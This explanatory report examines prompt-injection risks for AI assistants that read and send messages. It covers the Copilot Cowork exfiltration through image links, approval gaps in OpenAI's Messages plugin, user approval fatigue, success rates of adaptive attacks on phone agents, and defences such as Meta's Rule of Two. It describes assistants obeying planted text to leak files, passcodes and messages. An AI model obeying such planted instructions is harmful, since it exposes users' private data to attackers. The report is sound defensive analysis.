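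The other case is closer to private messaging. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft assistant that can search an employee's files and send emails and Teams messages. Microsoft's documentation says that Cowork asks for permission before sending either. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

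The exception can let data reach a stranger, because even a message to oneself in Outlook or Teams can contain images that load from outside websites. In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) that contained planted text. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork obtained links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. It put these links in the web addresses of images and sent the images to the user in a Teams message. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files. Link previews could leak passcodes in a similar way.

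The user could not have caught the problem by checking Cowork's record of its actions, because the record did not show the contents of the message. PromptArmor also warns about scheduled tasks, which run without the user present. People might schedule a weekly review, for example, and an injected instruction could then take effect every week.

PromptArmor reports that the attack worked in all five of its trials. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about 5% of the time. But one success is enough to show that the approval rule had a gap. Willison (2026) also pointed to the combination of unapproved messages to the user's own inbox and images that load when the user opens those messages.

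PromptArmor published the case as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and its account includes no response from Microsoft. PromptArmor separately reported to Microsoft a flaw that let data leave Cowork's protected environment directly. Microsoft could remove the exception for messages to oneself, or keep it and block outside images and links in messages that Cowork writes. The second option would annoy users less and still stop this route.

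### The approval settings in OpenAI's Messages plugin

By default, OpenAI's plugin for Apple's Messages app has the user approve both the message and its recipients before ChatGPT sends anything, according to iClarified's summary of OpenAI's guide. This lets the user check the content and the recipients, provided that the prompt displays long messages in full and identifies the number behind a name. iClarified doesn't say whether the prompt also shows where the request came from. If it doesn't, a user who sees an unexpected draft would have to work out whether ChatGPT was interpreting their own request or following a sentence in someone else's message.

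The user can agree to the prompt by choosing "Allow once", which approves a single message, or "Always allow sending to this chat", after which ChatGPT no longer asks before sending anything to that conversation. OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review and advises users to turn it on only when they find the risk acceptable. To go back to approving each message, the user has to open the Computer use settings, select Manage next to Messages, and remove the chat from the always-allowed list.

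A standing approval fixes the recipient but doesn't limit the content. Suppose a user grants standing approval for a chat with their partner because ChatGPT often sends the partner travel times. A planted instruction could then make ChatGPT send the partner a confidential work conversation without asking the user. This would be embarrassing, but the attacker wouldn't have the text.

A group chat is riskier because the attacker may be a member. If a user has given standing approval to a neighbourhood group of 40 people, any of the other 39 could post a planted instruction. If the instruction worked, ChatGPT could post a passcode or another private message to the group, where the attacker would read it. The attacker wouldn't need to change the recipient, the part of a message that standing approval still restricts. Someone who joins after the user has approved the group could do the same, unless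 the plugin cancels the approval when the membership changes. Accounts of the plugin report no test of this attack, and OpenAI's other safeguards might stop it. The approval prompt would not, because the user has turned it off for that chat.

OpenAI is more cautious about standing approvals for some other connections. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, says that "Always allow" is not available for actions that need additional safety review, and it lists sending a message among the actions that may need one. OpenAI also does not offer the option in these prompts to members of employer-managed workspaces. A user of the Messages plugin might therefore be able to give a broader approval for personal texts than an employee can give for a work app.

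### When the prompt can't appear

OpenAI also lists as a known issue that Messages may be unable to display the confirmation if the user has set a task to "Full access" or turned off approval prompts in some other way. What happens then depends on how the plugin handles a missing answer. It fails closed if it blocks the action, and fails open if it lets the action through. A messaging assistant should fail closed, since the user can send a delayed text later but can't take back a leaked one.

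iClarified's summary doesn't explicitly say whether the message goes out. It does describe the missing prompt as the confirmation "needed to send a message", which implies that the text stays unsent. OpenAI's suggested workaround points the same way, because it tells users to switch to a mode in which the prompt can appear. If texts were going out without approval, users would need a security fix and not a way to get the prompt back. So the plugin probably fails closed, though a clear statement from OpenAI would be better than an inference from its wording.

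The protection this workaround provides depends on which of two modes the user chooses. OpenAI says the user is the reviewer under "Ask for approval". Under "Approve for me", which the settings call "Auto-review", ChatGPT automatically reviews requests for additional access, and OpenAI warns that this review can make mistakes. It is unclear whether the automatic review can approve a text message or whether the user must still approve it. "Ask for approval" is therefore the safer choice for users who want to see every message before it is sent.

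Full access carries a wider risk even if the plugin does fail closed, because failing closed applies only to the plugin's own sending tool. OpenAI says that in this mode ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands that use the network without the user's approval. A planted instruction that could not make ChatGPT send a text through the plugin might therefore still make it send data out another way.

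Failing closed also inconveniences users, who may look for a way around it. Someone whose texts repeatedly go unsent might give standing approval to more chats, whether or not that solves the problem. OpenAI could make this less likely by having the plugin explain which setting is responsible whenever it holds back a text.

### Reading without a prompt

Most approval prompts cover actions that change or send something. Mistral AI promises users of its Work agent that "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." Its *Safety and approvals* applies this to anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes, but does not list reading. OpenAI lets users of connected apps choose "Always ask," which covers reading as well as changes, or "Allow read actions," which lets ChatGPT read without asking.

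Sataua reported that the Messages plugin reads messages only on request. The request itself serves as permission, and the user gets no further prompt about each message. Someone who asks what they missed this morning may be thinking of a family chat, but the results could also include a sign-in code from their bank. The code then becomes part of the text the model works from, although the user never decided to share it.

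Once the assistant has read the code, the prompt for sending texts protects it only from being sent as a text, not from leaving by another route, such as in a web address. In the Comet demonstration, a prompt before the Reddit post could have stopped the code from leaving, but Comet's assistant would already have read it.

Asking the user to confirm every read would not fully solve the problem. A prompt for sending can display the whole message, because the message already exists, but a prompt for reading may appear before the program has fetched anything. It could name a chat and a period, such as all texts from the last hour, but it wouldn't show that a bank had sent a code 30 seconds earlier. To give a more specific warning, the program would have to fetch the messages and check them for codes before passing any of them to the model.

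## Do people notice and refuse a bad request?

Even an accurate confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it, notice the problem and refuse. Researchers have tested this mainly with people supervising coding and browsing assistants, and these people often approved requests they should have refused.

### Why people stop reading

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Someone who has approved forty harmless texts may approve the next one without reading it. In work on AI agents, this is usually called approval fatigue.

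The finding is older than AI assistants. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. Akhawe and Felt's more encouraging 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depended heavily on its design.

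Users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate doesn't only reflect vigilance.

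*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. This looks like habituation, though the reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually acceptable.

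Tired users also turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had acted under automatic approval. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI's Messages plugin has an "Always allow" option that similarly lets users stop repeated prompts.

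An attacker might cause the fatigue deliberately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks. In a messaging app, a stranger could send several harmless questions, each leading the assistant to propose a reply, before sending the malicious message.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a user refuses 1 in 50 whatever it contains, perhaps because they are in a hurry or press the wrong button. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

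| | Malicious requests | Good requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused | 2 | 1,998 |
| Approved | 98 | 97,902 |

The prompt stops 2 of 100 attacks and blocks 1,998 messages the user wanted to send. At ten requests a day, this user would face an attack about once every 100 days and would almost certainly approve it.

This user approves 98% of requests, close to the figure for Claude Code. But a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, because almost every request is good. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

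Paying attention helps, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem, which is that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and a more careful user catches half of them but wrongly refuses 1 in 50 good requests. This user stops 50 attacks but also refuses 1,998 good requests, so about 98% of their refusals are mistakes. After repeatedly finding that refused requests were fine, they have good reason to become less suspicious.

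### Tests with planted requests

Anthropic tested whether people refuse bad requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with habituation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users might do better than the testers, but probably not well enough to make prompts a strong defence in long coding sessions.

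Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, in tasks that included email and calendars. Half the requests were malicious. Participants approved 55.0% of the malicious requests when a conventional approval prompt gave a short description. They approved 24.2% with the fullest display, which showed the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. Most of the improvement came from the added information. Organising it around the action's effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this.

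The fuller display also raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds and lowered approval of good requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. If these rates held when only 1 request in 1,000 was malicious, people using the fuller display would stop about 76 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example but refuse about 14,000 good requests. People using the conventional prompt would stop 45 attacks and refuse about 8,300 good requests. The rates would probably not hold, because few people would keep using an assistant while refusing so much of its useful work. Participants also had more reason to stay alert than ordinary users do, because half the requests they saw were attacks.

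Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Most of them refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 12 let it read private messages. The study had no attacker, and the unrequested actions often looked like extra help. A planted instruction could lead to a request that looks just as helpful.

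Attacks seem even harder to spot when people aren't asked to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. When the only warning was a notice at the start, participants spotted something unusual in 8.6% of cases. In one task, a hostile email made the agent reply with private information and delete the evidence. Participants spotted this 9.3% of the time with the notice and 15% of the time when an alert interrupted them. The alert helped much more in a web search task, where the problem was easier to check. The paper gives different group sizes in its methods and results, so the comparison between warnings may be unreliable.

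### The case for asking

Even weak prompts stop some attacks, and a refusal can protect other people if the user reports it. If an attacker tries the same attack on 20 users and each independently has a 13.6% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.864²⁰, or about 95%. The other users may still lose their data, but a report could alert the assistant's maker early.

People can also supervise well when that is their main task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. In ten of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. When Operator asked for confirmation,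 for example before placing an order, they almost always checked what it was doing.

But they focused on the path Operator had taken and missed things elsewhere on the page. A user checking a draft text could similarly overlook the stranger's message that led the assistant to write it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. The drop in refusals during Anthropic's sessions supports this idea, but Yan's results do not. In one of Yan's groups, software handled the routine actions and participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked slightly less of the overreach (53.9%). Another group, who set rules in advance for when the assistant should ask, saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only about 40%. Of the 23 who had chosen to be asked about private information, 17 then let the assistant read private messages.

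This comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because participants who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see that prompt. The study also took about 11 minutes, too short to show how months of prompts affect attention. Fewer prompts may still slow habituation, but Yan's results give no reason to assume that people will examine a prompt carefully just because it is rare.

### Are messages easier to judge than commands?

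A text to a friend should be easier to judge than a shell command. The user knows the friend, understands the language and has some idea of what they would normally write to that person. A command may look routine while running code the user hasn't seen. If an assistant asks to send a bank's passcode to an unknown number, most people who read the request should realise something is wrong.

A leak inside an otherwise good reply is harder to catch. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people one of six situations, such as answering a friend, replying to their mother or updating colleagues on Slack. Participants wrote their own message and compared it with a language model's version, which revealed something it shouldn't have. The model's reply to the mother, for instance, contained confidential information about work.

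Nearly half the participants (48.0%) preferred the model's version or thought both were good. The researchers then asked them which disclosures they considered harmful. By their answers, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in their own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if they sent the model's version only when they preferred it, and to 55.0% if they also sent it when they liked both. Participants could see the full text and had not sat through a long series of prompts. Many chose based on tone or wording and didn't mention privacy.

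Of these studies, this one most closely resembles approving messages, but it had no attacker, and participants compared two drafts instead of approving or refusing one. The secrets were fictional, so participants may have cared less about them than about their own. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker who is already a friend or group chat member has an advantage, because the recipient looks right and the user has to notice a sentence that doesn't belong.

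People also miss things in text they are used to skipping. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions in privacy policies on test websites. Of 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 then entered sensitive information that the task didn't need. The same attack succeeded against six agents at rates from 18% for Operator to 74% for one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though these were models from 2024 and early 2025. The people were doing the tasks themselves, not supervising an agent. Their failure rate is a reason to worry about long forwarded messages and attachments, but it is weak evidence about a two-line text, which people are much more likely to read.

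None of these studies, and no other known study, planted an instruction in a messaging assistant's inbox and recorded whether users approved the resulting message. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of attack tests that includes messenger and email tasks, assumes that nobody is supervising the agent, but acknowledges that real users might see the malicious message and intervene. Users may well have already read it in the chat, so they have a chance to catch the attack, whereas a developer approving an obscure command often does not.

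Habituation probably carries over to messaging, because researchers have found it in dialogs as different as cookie-style consent notices and coding prompts. The exact rates do not carry over, because developers may see hundreds of prompts a day. Someone who sends a few texts through an assistant will see far fewer, so fatigue could take longer to build.

### Voice assistants and small screens

People often message on phones, but Li and colleagues excluded phones from their study, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* required a desktop computer. Their results may therefore overstate how well prompts work on smaller devices. The display that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' study showed the user's instructions, a history of events and the proposed action together. A phone could show all this only with scrolling, and a watch could show very little of it.

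A message read aloud takes longer to check than one on a screen, and mistakes are harder to catch. At 150 words a minute, an assistant needs 30 seconds to read out a 75-word message, and the listener can't glance back at the recipient's name. A phone number or web address is difficult to verify by ear. If the assistant summarises the message to save time, the user approves it without hearing the exact text.

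This matters little for a short text to a saved contact, such as one saying the user will be ten minutes late, because the assistant can read out the recipient and every word in a few seconds. A spoken "yes" is much weaker evidence that the user has checked a message with a link, an attachment or an unfamiliar number, and the assistant would do better to wait until the user can look at a screen.

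## How often do these attacks succeed?

A confirmation prompt matters only after planted text has misled the model. In tests published in 2026, planted text misled the model in anywhere from 0% to 100% of attempts. The choice of model explains part of this range, but much of it comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. If 12 of 50 planted messages make an assistant forward a chat, the rate is 24%. Researchers have to decide what counts as an attempt and as a success.

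*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two programs that let a language model operate an Android phone. It recorded whether the planted instruction entered the agent's plan, whether the agent took any step towards it, and whether the agent finished the attacker's task. In one set of five trials, an instruction planted in a calendar entry entered the plan three times and the agent acted on it twice, but the agent never finished the task. The success rate is therefore 0% if only finished tasks count, or 40% if any step towards the task counts. For a messaging assistant, the stricter definition could hide harm, because an agent that stops halfway may already have leaked a passcode by opening a web address that contains it.

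Planted text also can't work if the agent never reads it. In *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person with a security background decided in advance where to plant text for three phone agents. The agents took different routes through the apps and missed the text in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. If a test counts each miss as a failed attack, an agent that gets lost will seem more resistant to attacks than it is. GUI-Owl, a small model designed to run on the phone itself, missed the text most often, and simple attacks also fooled it most often.

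### Tests on phones

MobileSafetyBench (2024), an early benchmark, tested agents on an emulated Android phone for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection and for ordinary safe behaviour. Newer tests resemble messaging more closely.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including WhatsApp and Telegram. They used an image-editing model to produce 1,111 altered screenshots, planting text where other people's words normally appear, such as in chat messages, comments and reviews. Five models each received a screenshot with a harmless goal from a user and chose the next action, such as a tap or a swipe. The attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action.

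Success rates for the five models ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's goal mattered much more than the choice of model. On average, planted text made the agent wait 72% of the time but made it go back a screen only 8% of the time. Guo and colleagues think models tend to obey requests that read like ordinary guidance, such as a request to wait while something loads. Getting the agent to tap an outside link, the attack that matters most for private messages, worked 40% of the time.

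The average success rate was 21% on WhatsApp and 25% on Telegram, compared with 43% on Amazon. Guo and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the screen shows other people's content, since chat bubbles leave less room for planted text than product reviews. The averages for the messengers are based on only about 100 screenshots each, and a real attacker could send a longer message or several in a row.

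These rates probably include some ordinary mistakes, because Guo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without planted text and worded the users' goals so that several places on the screen were plausible targets. A model could therefore tap the attacker's text without being influenced by it. The models were also fairly old or small by 2026 standards, and no test involved a passcode or an agent sending a private message. MIRAGE is better evidence of which goals are easy for an attacker to achieve than of how often a current assistant would leak a chat.

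People rated some of the altered screenshots more convincing than others, but in a sample of 200 scored by a language model, the realistic ones were no more likely to fool the agents. Attackers apparently don't need realism to get past the model, though they may need it to keep the user from noticing.

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials on real Android phones. Their agents relied mainly on the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that Android provides for screen readers. In the trials closest to messaging, the user asked the agent to review recent notifications, one of which contained planted text. The table also shows results for trials with text planted in the notes field of a contact called "Mom".

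| Model and program | Notification | Contact's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B in MobileRun (20 trials each) | 80% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B in Mobile-Use (5 trials each) | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B in MobileRun (20 trials each) | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B in Mobile-Use (5 trials each) | 0% | 0% |

The program around the model can matter as much as the model. Across the eight places where the researchers planted text in both programs, attacks on Qwen had an average success rate of 49% in MobileRun but 15% in Mobile-Use. For Gemma, the rates were 80% and 75%. Screenshots seemed to help Qwen resist attacks through notifications, which worked in 5 of 10 MobileRun trials without screenshots and in none of 10 with them. But in MobileRun's simpler mode, adding screenshots raised the average success rate of all the attacks on Gemma from 85% to 90%.

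The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail all five trials in about one set out of 20. The attacker's goal was also mild. The planted text told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in its answer. The agent didn't have to send anything to an attacker, and a model might be less likely to follow a request for a bank's passcode.

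The researchers tried more harmful goals, such as sending out data the agent had seen, by altering a guide that MobileRun keeps for operating a particular app. This worked in all 20 trials. However, an attacker would need a way to change that guide, and an incoming message doesn't provide one.

### When the attacker adapts

In both studies, the researchers wrote the planted text without seeing how the agent reacted to it. A real attacker can get a copy of the same assistant and test the text on it first. Jin and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 83 attacks in 12 Android apps. Forty-four of the attacks planted text in content that a stranger could supply, such as an email, a text message or a product page. The other 39 used fake dialog boxes inside apps that the attacker had tampered with, which someone who can only send messages could not do.

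Their system, MobileProbe, first monitors the agent as it carries out the user's task normally and picks the page where planted text seems most likely to work. A language model then writes several versions of the text. MobileProbe tries each version on the agent, checks whether the agent ignored, refused or partly followed it, and rewrites the most promising ones. It can run the agent up to 15 times per task. The table shows the results for the 44 attacks that used only planted text.

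| How the researchers wrote the text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model for screen actions | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an older benchmark | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.9% |
| Written by a model in one go, without feedback | 7.6% | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Rewritten by MobileProbe using feedback | 81.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |

Assistants built on Gemini and GUI-Owl are almost equally vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, although the Gemini assistant looks about four times as safe when tested with the older wording. A low success rate for attacks with fixed text may therefore show only that the model resists that particular text. Most of MobileProbe's advantage came from rewriting. Without it, the success rate against Gemini across all 83 attacks fell from 85.1% to 28.5%.

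The 81.8% is how often the system found a working message within 15 runs, not the chance that a single message works. The researchers could also read the agent's reasoning, which a commercial assistant may not show in full. They sometimes counted an attack as successful when the agent tried to obey but wasn't capable enough to finish. A message that works in testing might fail on a victim whose inbox and request are different. But the attacker can do all the failed runs on their own phone, so the victim may receive only the version that worked.

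In one successful attack, the user had asked the agent only to confirm a meeting by email. The attacker had planted text in the email claiming that the sender's phone number had changed and asking for a confirmation by SMS as well. The agent replied to the email, then texted the meeting time to the attacker's number. No example involved a one-time passcode. The closest example was a fake dialog that got the agent to send a contract's tracking code to an unauthorised account on the workplace messenger Mattermost.

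Leaking data was among the easier goals for attackers. Across all 83 attacks, those designed to make Gemini leak data succeeded 88.9% of the time, while those designed to stop it from completing the user's task succeeded 75.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest that models resist text that contradicts the user's request more than text that adds a step to it. Forwarding a copy of a message only adds a step. It is also hard to notice, because Gemini still completed the user's task in 68.1% of successful attacks on tasks it could normally do.

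Jin and colleagues excluded notification text from MobileProbe because banners disappear quickly and hold little text, so an agent that relies on screenshots may miss them. *Not an A11y* shows that notifications can still be dangerous when an agent reads them another way.

### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. These tests mostly cover browsing, coding or general tool use, but they include newer models than the phone studies do.

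Some of the figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark measures whether any of several attempts worked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer results. OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and reports the average over single attempts. Those results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

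Anthropic tested browsing with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a later browser test, and VentureBeat covers tests in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. The table shows what is known about safeguards outside the model, such as software that scans for planted instructions.

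| Model and task | Tester | Attack success rate | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general | Gray Swan | 4.7% in 1 try, 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Anthropic | 8.0% of attempts | Off | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Anthropic | 1.4% of attempts | On | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | Anthropic | 17.8% in 1 try, 78.6% in 200 | Off | VentureBeat |
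| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | Anthropic | 57.1% in 200 tries | On | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, general | Gray Swan | 0.2% in 1 try, 2.0% in 15 | Unclear | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Anthropic | 0% in 129 scenarios | Unclear | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general | Gray Swan | 20.0% in 15 tries | Unclear | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, third-party content | OpenAI | 3.77% of attempts | Unclear | TechRepublic |
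| GPT-6 Astra, third-party content | OpenAI | 0.21% of attempts | Unclear | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two reported attack success rates, 3.77% from OpenAI and 20.0% from Gray Swan. OpenAI averaged single attempts, while Gray Swan checked whether any of 15 attempts worked. They also used different attacks, so the figures don't conflict. But a company that wanted its model to look safe could choose to report a single-attempt rate, and a competitor could choose to report a 15-attempt rate for the same model.

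Success rates against the same model vary by task. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen. An assistant that reads and sends messages by operating the screen is closer to the second case.

Safeguards greatly reduced the success rate in Anthropic's browser test, but much less for screen control, where a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. The 1.4% for the browser is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The share of test environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be much higher.

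Both companies report large improvements. In Gray Swan's 15-attempt test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra's 0.21% rate is about one-eighteenth of Sol's. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models did too well on them for the results to be useful.

The real gains may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than others. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result for Opus 5, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and it is weak evidence about kinds of attack that Anthropic didn't include. The phone studies did not test Opus 5 or Astra, so their highest rates may be out of date for the best models, though many assistants run on cheaper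 models.

### One per cent, a hundred times

Even a low success rate can add up, as in the earlier example of twenty messages with a 5% chance each. If each hostile message has a probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* messages works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it is about 18%. Only hostile messages that the assistant reads count toward the 100, so getting many ordinary messages does not by itself put someone at much risk.

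Real attempts aren't independent, and the published results show how far off the formula can be.

| Model | Rate in 1 try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, general | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, general | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

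The formula's estimate is too high in every row because the one-try rate averages easy and hard cases, and attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few tries. Suppose 2% of assistants follow a certain message half the time because of how their owners set them up, and the rest never follow it. The average success rate is then 1%. Sending each assistant the message 100 times will work on almost all of the vulnerable 2% and none of the others, so a randomly chosen user's risk is about 2%, not the 63% the formula gives. It is better to treat *n* as the number of different tricks tried than as the number of messages sent.

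The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because an attacker who learns from failures raises *p* with each attempt. In Jin and colleagues' tests, text that a model wrote in one go worked on Gemini 7.6% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would give a 69% chance of success, but MobileProbe reached 81.8% within 15 runs. The comparison is rough, since MobileProbe also started with better text and a collection of earlier successes.

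An attacker who doesn't care which users are affected can find many victims even with a low success rate. A message that works 1% of the time and goes to 100,000 people whose assistants read it will find about 1,000 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If most of those people use the same assistant, the number of victims will probably vary widely from one message to another, because a message that works on one copy may work on a large share of them until the developer blocks it for everyone.

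### Outside the laboratory

All these rates apply only when somebody attempts an attack. It is much harder to say how often criminals plant instructions for assistants that can read a person's messages, and none of the incidents described earlier is a confirmed case.

The Instagram takeovers were real crimes, but the attackers typed their requests to Meta's assistant themselves. Armis reported breaches through OpenClaw, which may or may not have involved injection. Researchers demonstrated attacks on WhatsApp connectors, Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini. These demonstrations prove that the methods worked on particular versions of those products, but not that criminals use them.

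There is little evidence about how often attackers attempt this outside of research. OpenAI said that few attackers had taken up the technique, but that statement allows for some attempts and is now about a year old. SafeBreach knew of no real attacks using its Gemini method, but outside researchers can't normally see the logs that would show them.

Victims may not realize that an attack has succeeded. Someone whose assistant has leaked a passcode may blame a reused password or a phishing email they don't remember. To confirm an injection, they would need a record of what the model had read before it acted, which most people don't keep.

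Criminals may also have had little reason to try these attacks so far. Ordinary phishing still works and reaches everyone with a phone, while an attack through an assistant works only on people who have connected one to their messages. OpenAI's Messages plugin came out only in August 2026 and Muse in September, so a low number of known cases before then is weak evidence of what will happen now that many more people use such assistants.

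## What can the makers of assistants do?

Training, filters and monitoring make an assistant less likely to follow planted instructions. Other defences prevent the assistant from taking certain actions, such as writing to a number the user never mentioned. These restrictions work even when the model follows the planted instructions, but they also block some things users want.

### Training, filters and monitoring

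Developers train models to ignore planted instructions by rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. This works less well on text unlike the training examples, which may be why Imperva's contact cards got through. Private messages are harder to handle because they often contain legitimate requests from friends. If Anna writes "send me the address", the user may well want the assistant to do it, so the model can't ignore every instruction in a message and has to predict which ones the user would approve of.

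Filters work on text before the model reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. One compares incoming text with the user's request and deletes instructions that don't belong. Simpler methods repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, or mark that text to make its origin clear. All rely on a model's learned behaviour, so none can guarantee that an attack will fail.

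A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a test in which two models checked web pages for fake cookie banners. With narrow instructions, the models missed other kinds of attack, and with broad ones they interfered with ordinary tasks. Similarly, a message filter that removed every request for a code or an address would remove legitimate requests too.

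Makers can use software to monitor the assistant's tool calls. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says the company moderates calls to outside MCP apps both "online and offline", which presumably means as they happen and afterwards. A check before sending could catch a six-digit number being sent to a stranger, but would probably miss a normal reply to a friend with one confidential sentence added. A later check can't recall the message, but it can help the company block the same attack elsewhere. Willison likes this part of OpenAI's approach because a company that runs the service for all its users can spot a new attack across them. The first victims still lose their data, and people who run their own agents may have nobody monitoring for attacks.

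### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Within one session, an assistant should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that leak no data, such as deleting email. An assistant that needs all three properties without starting a new session should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has some other reliable check.

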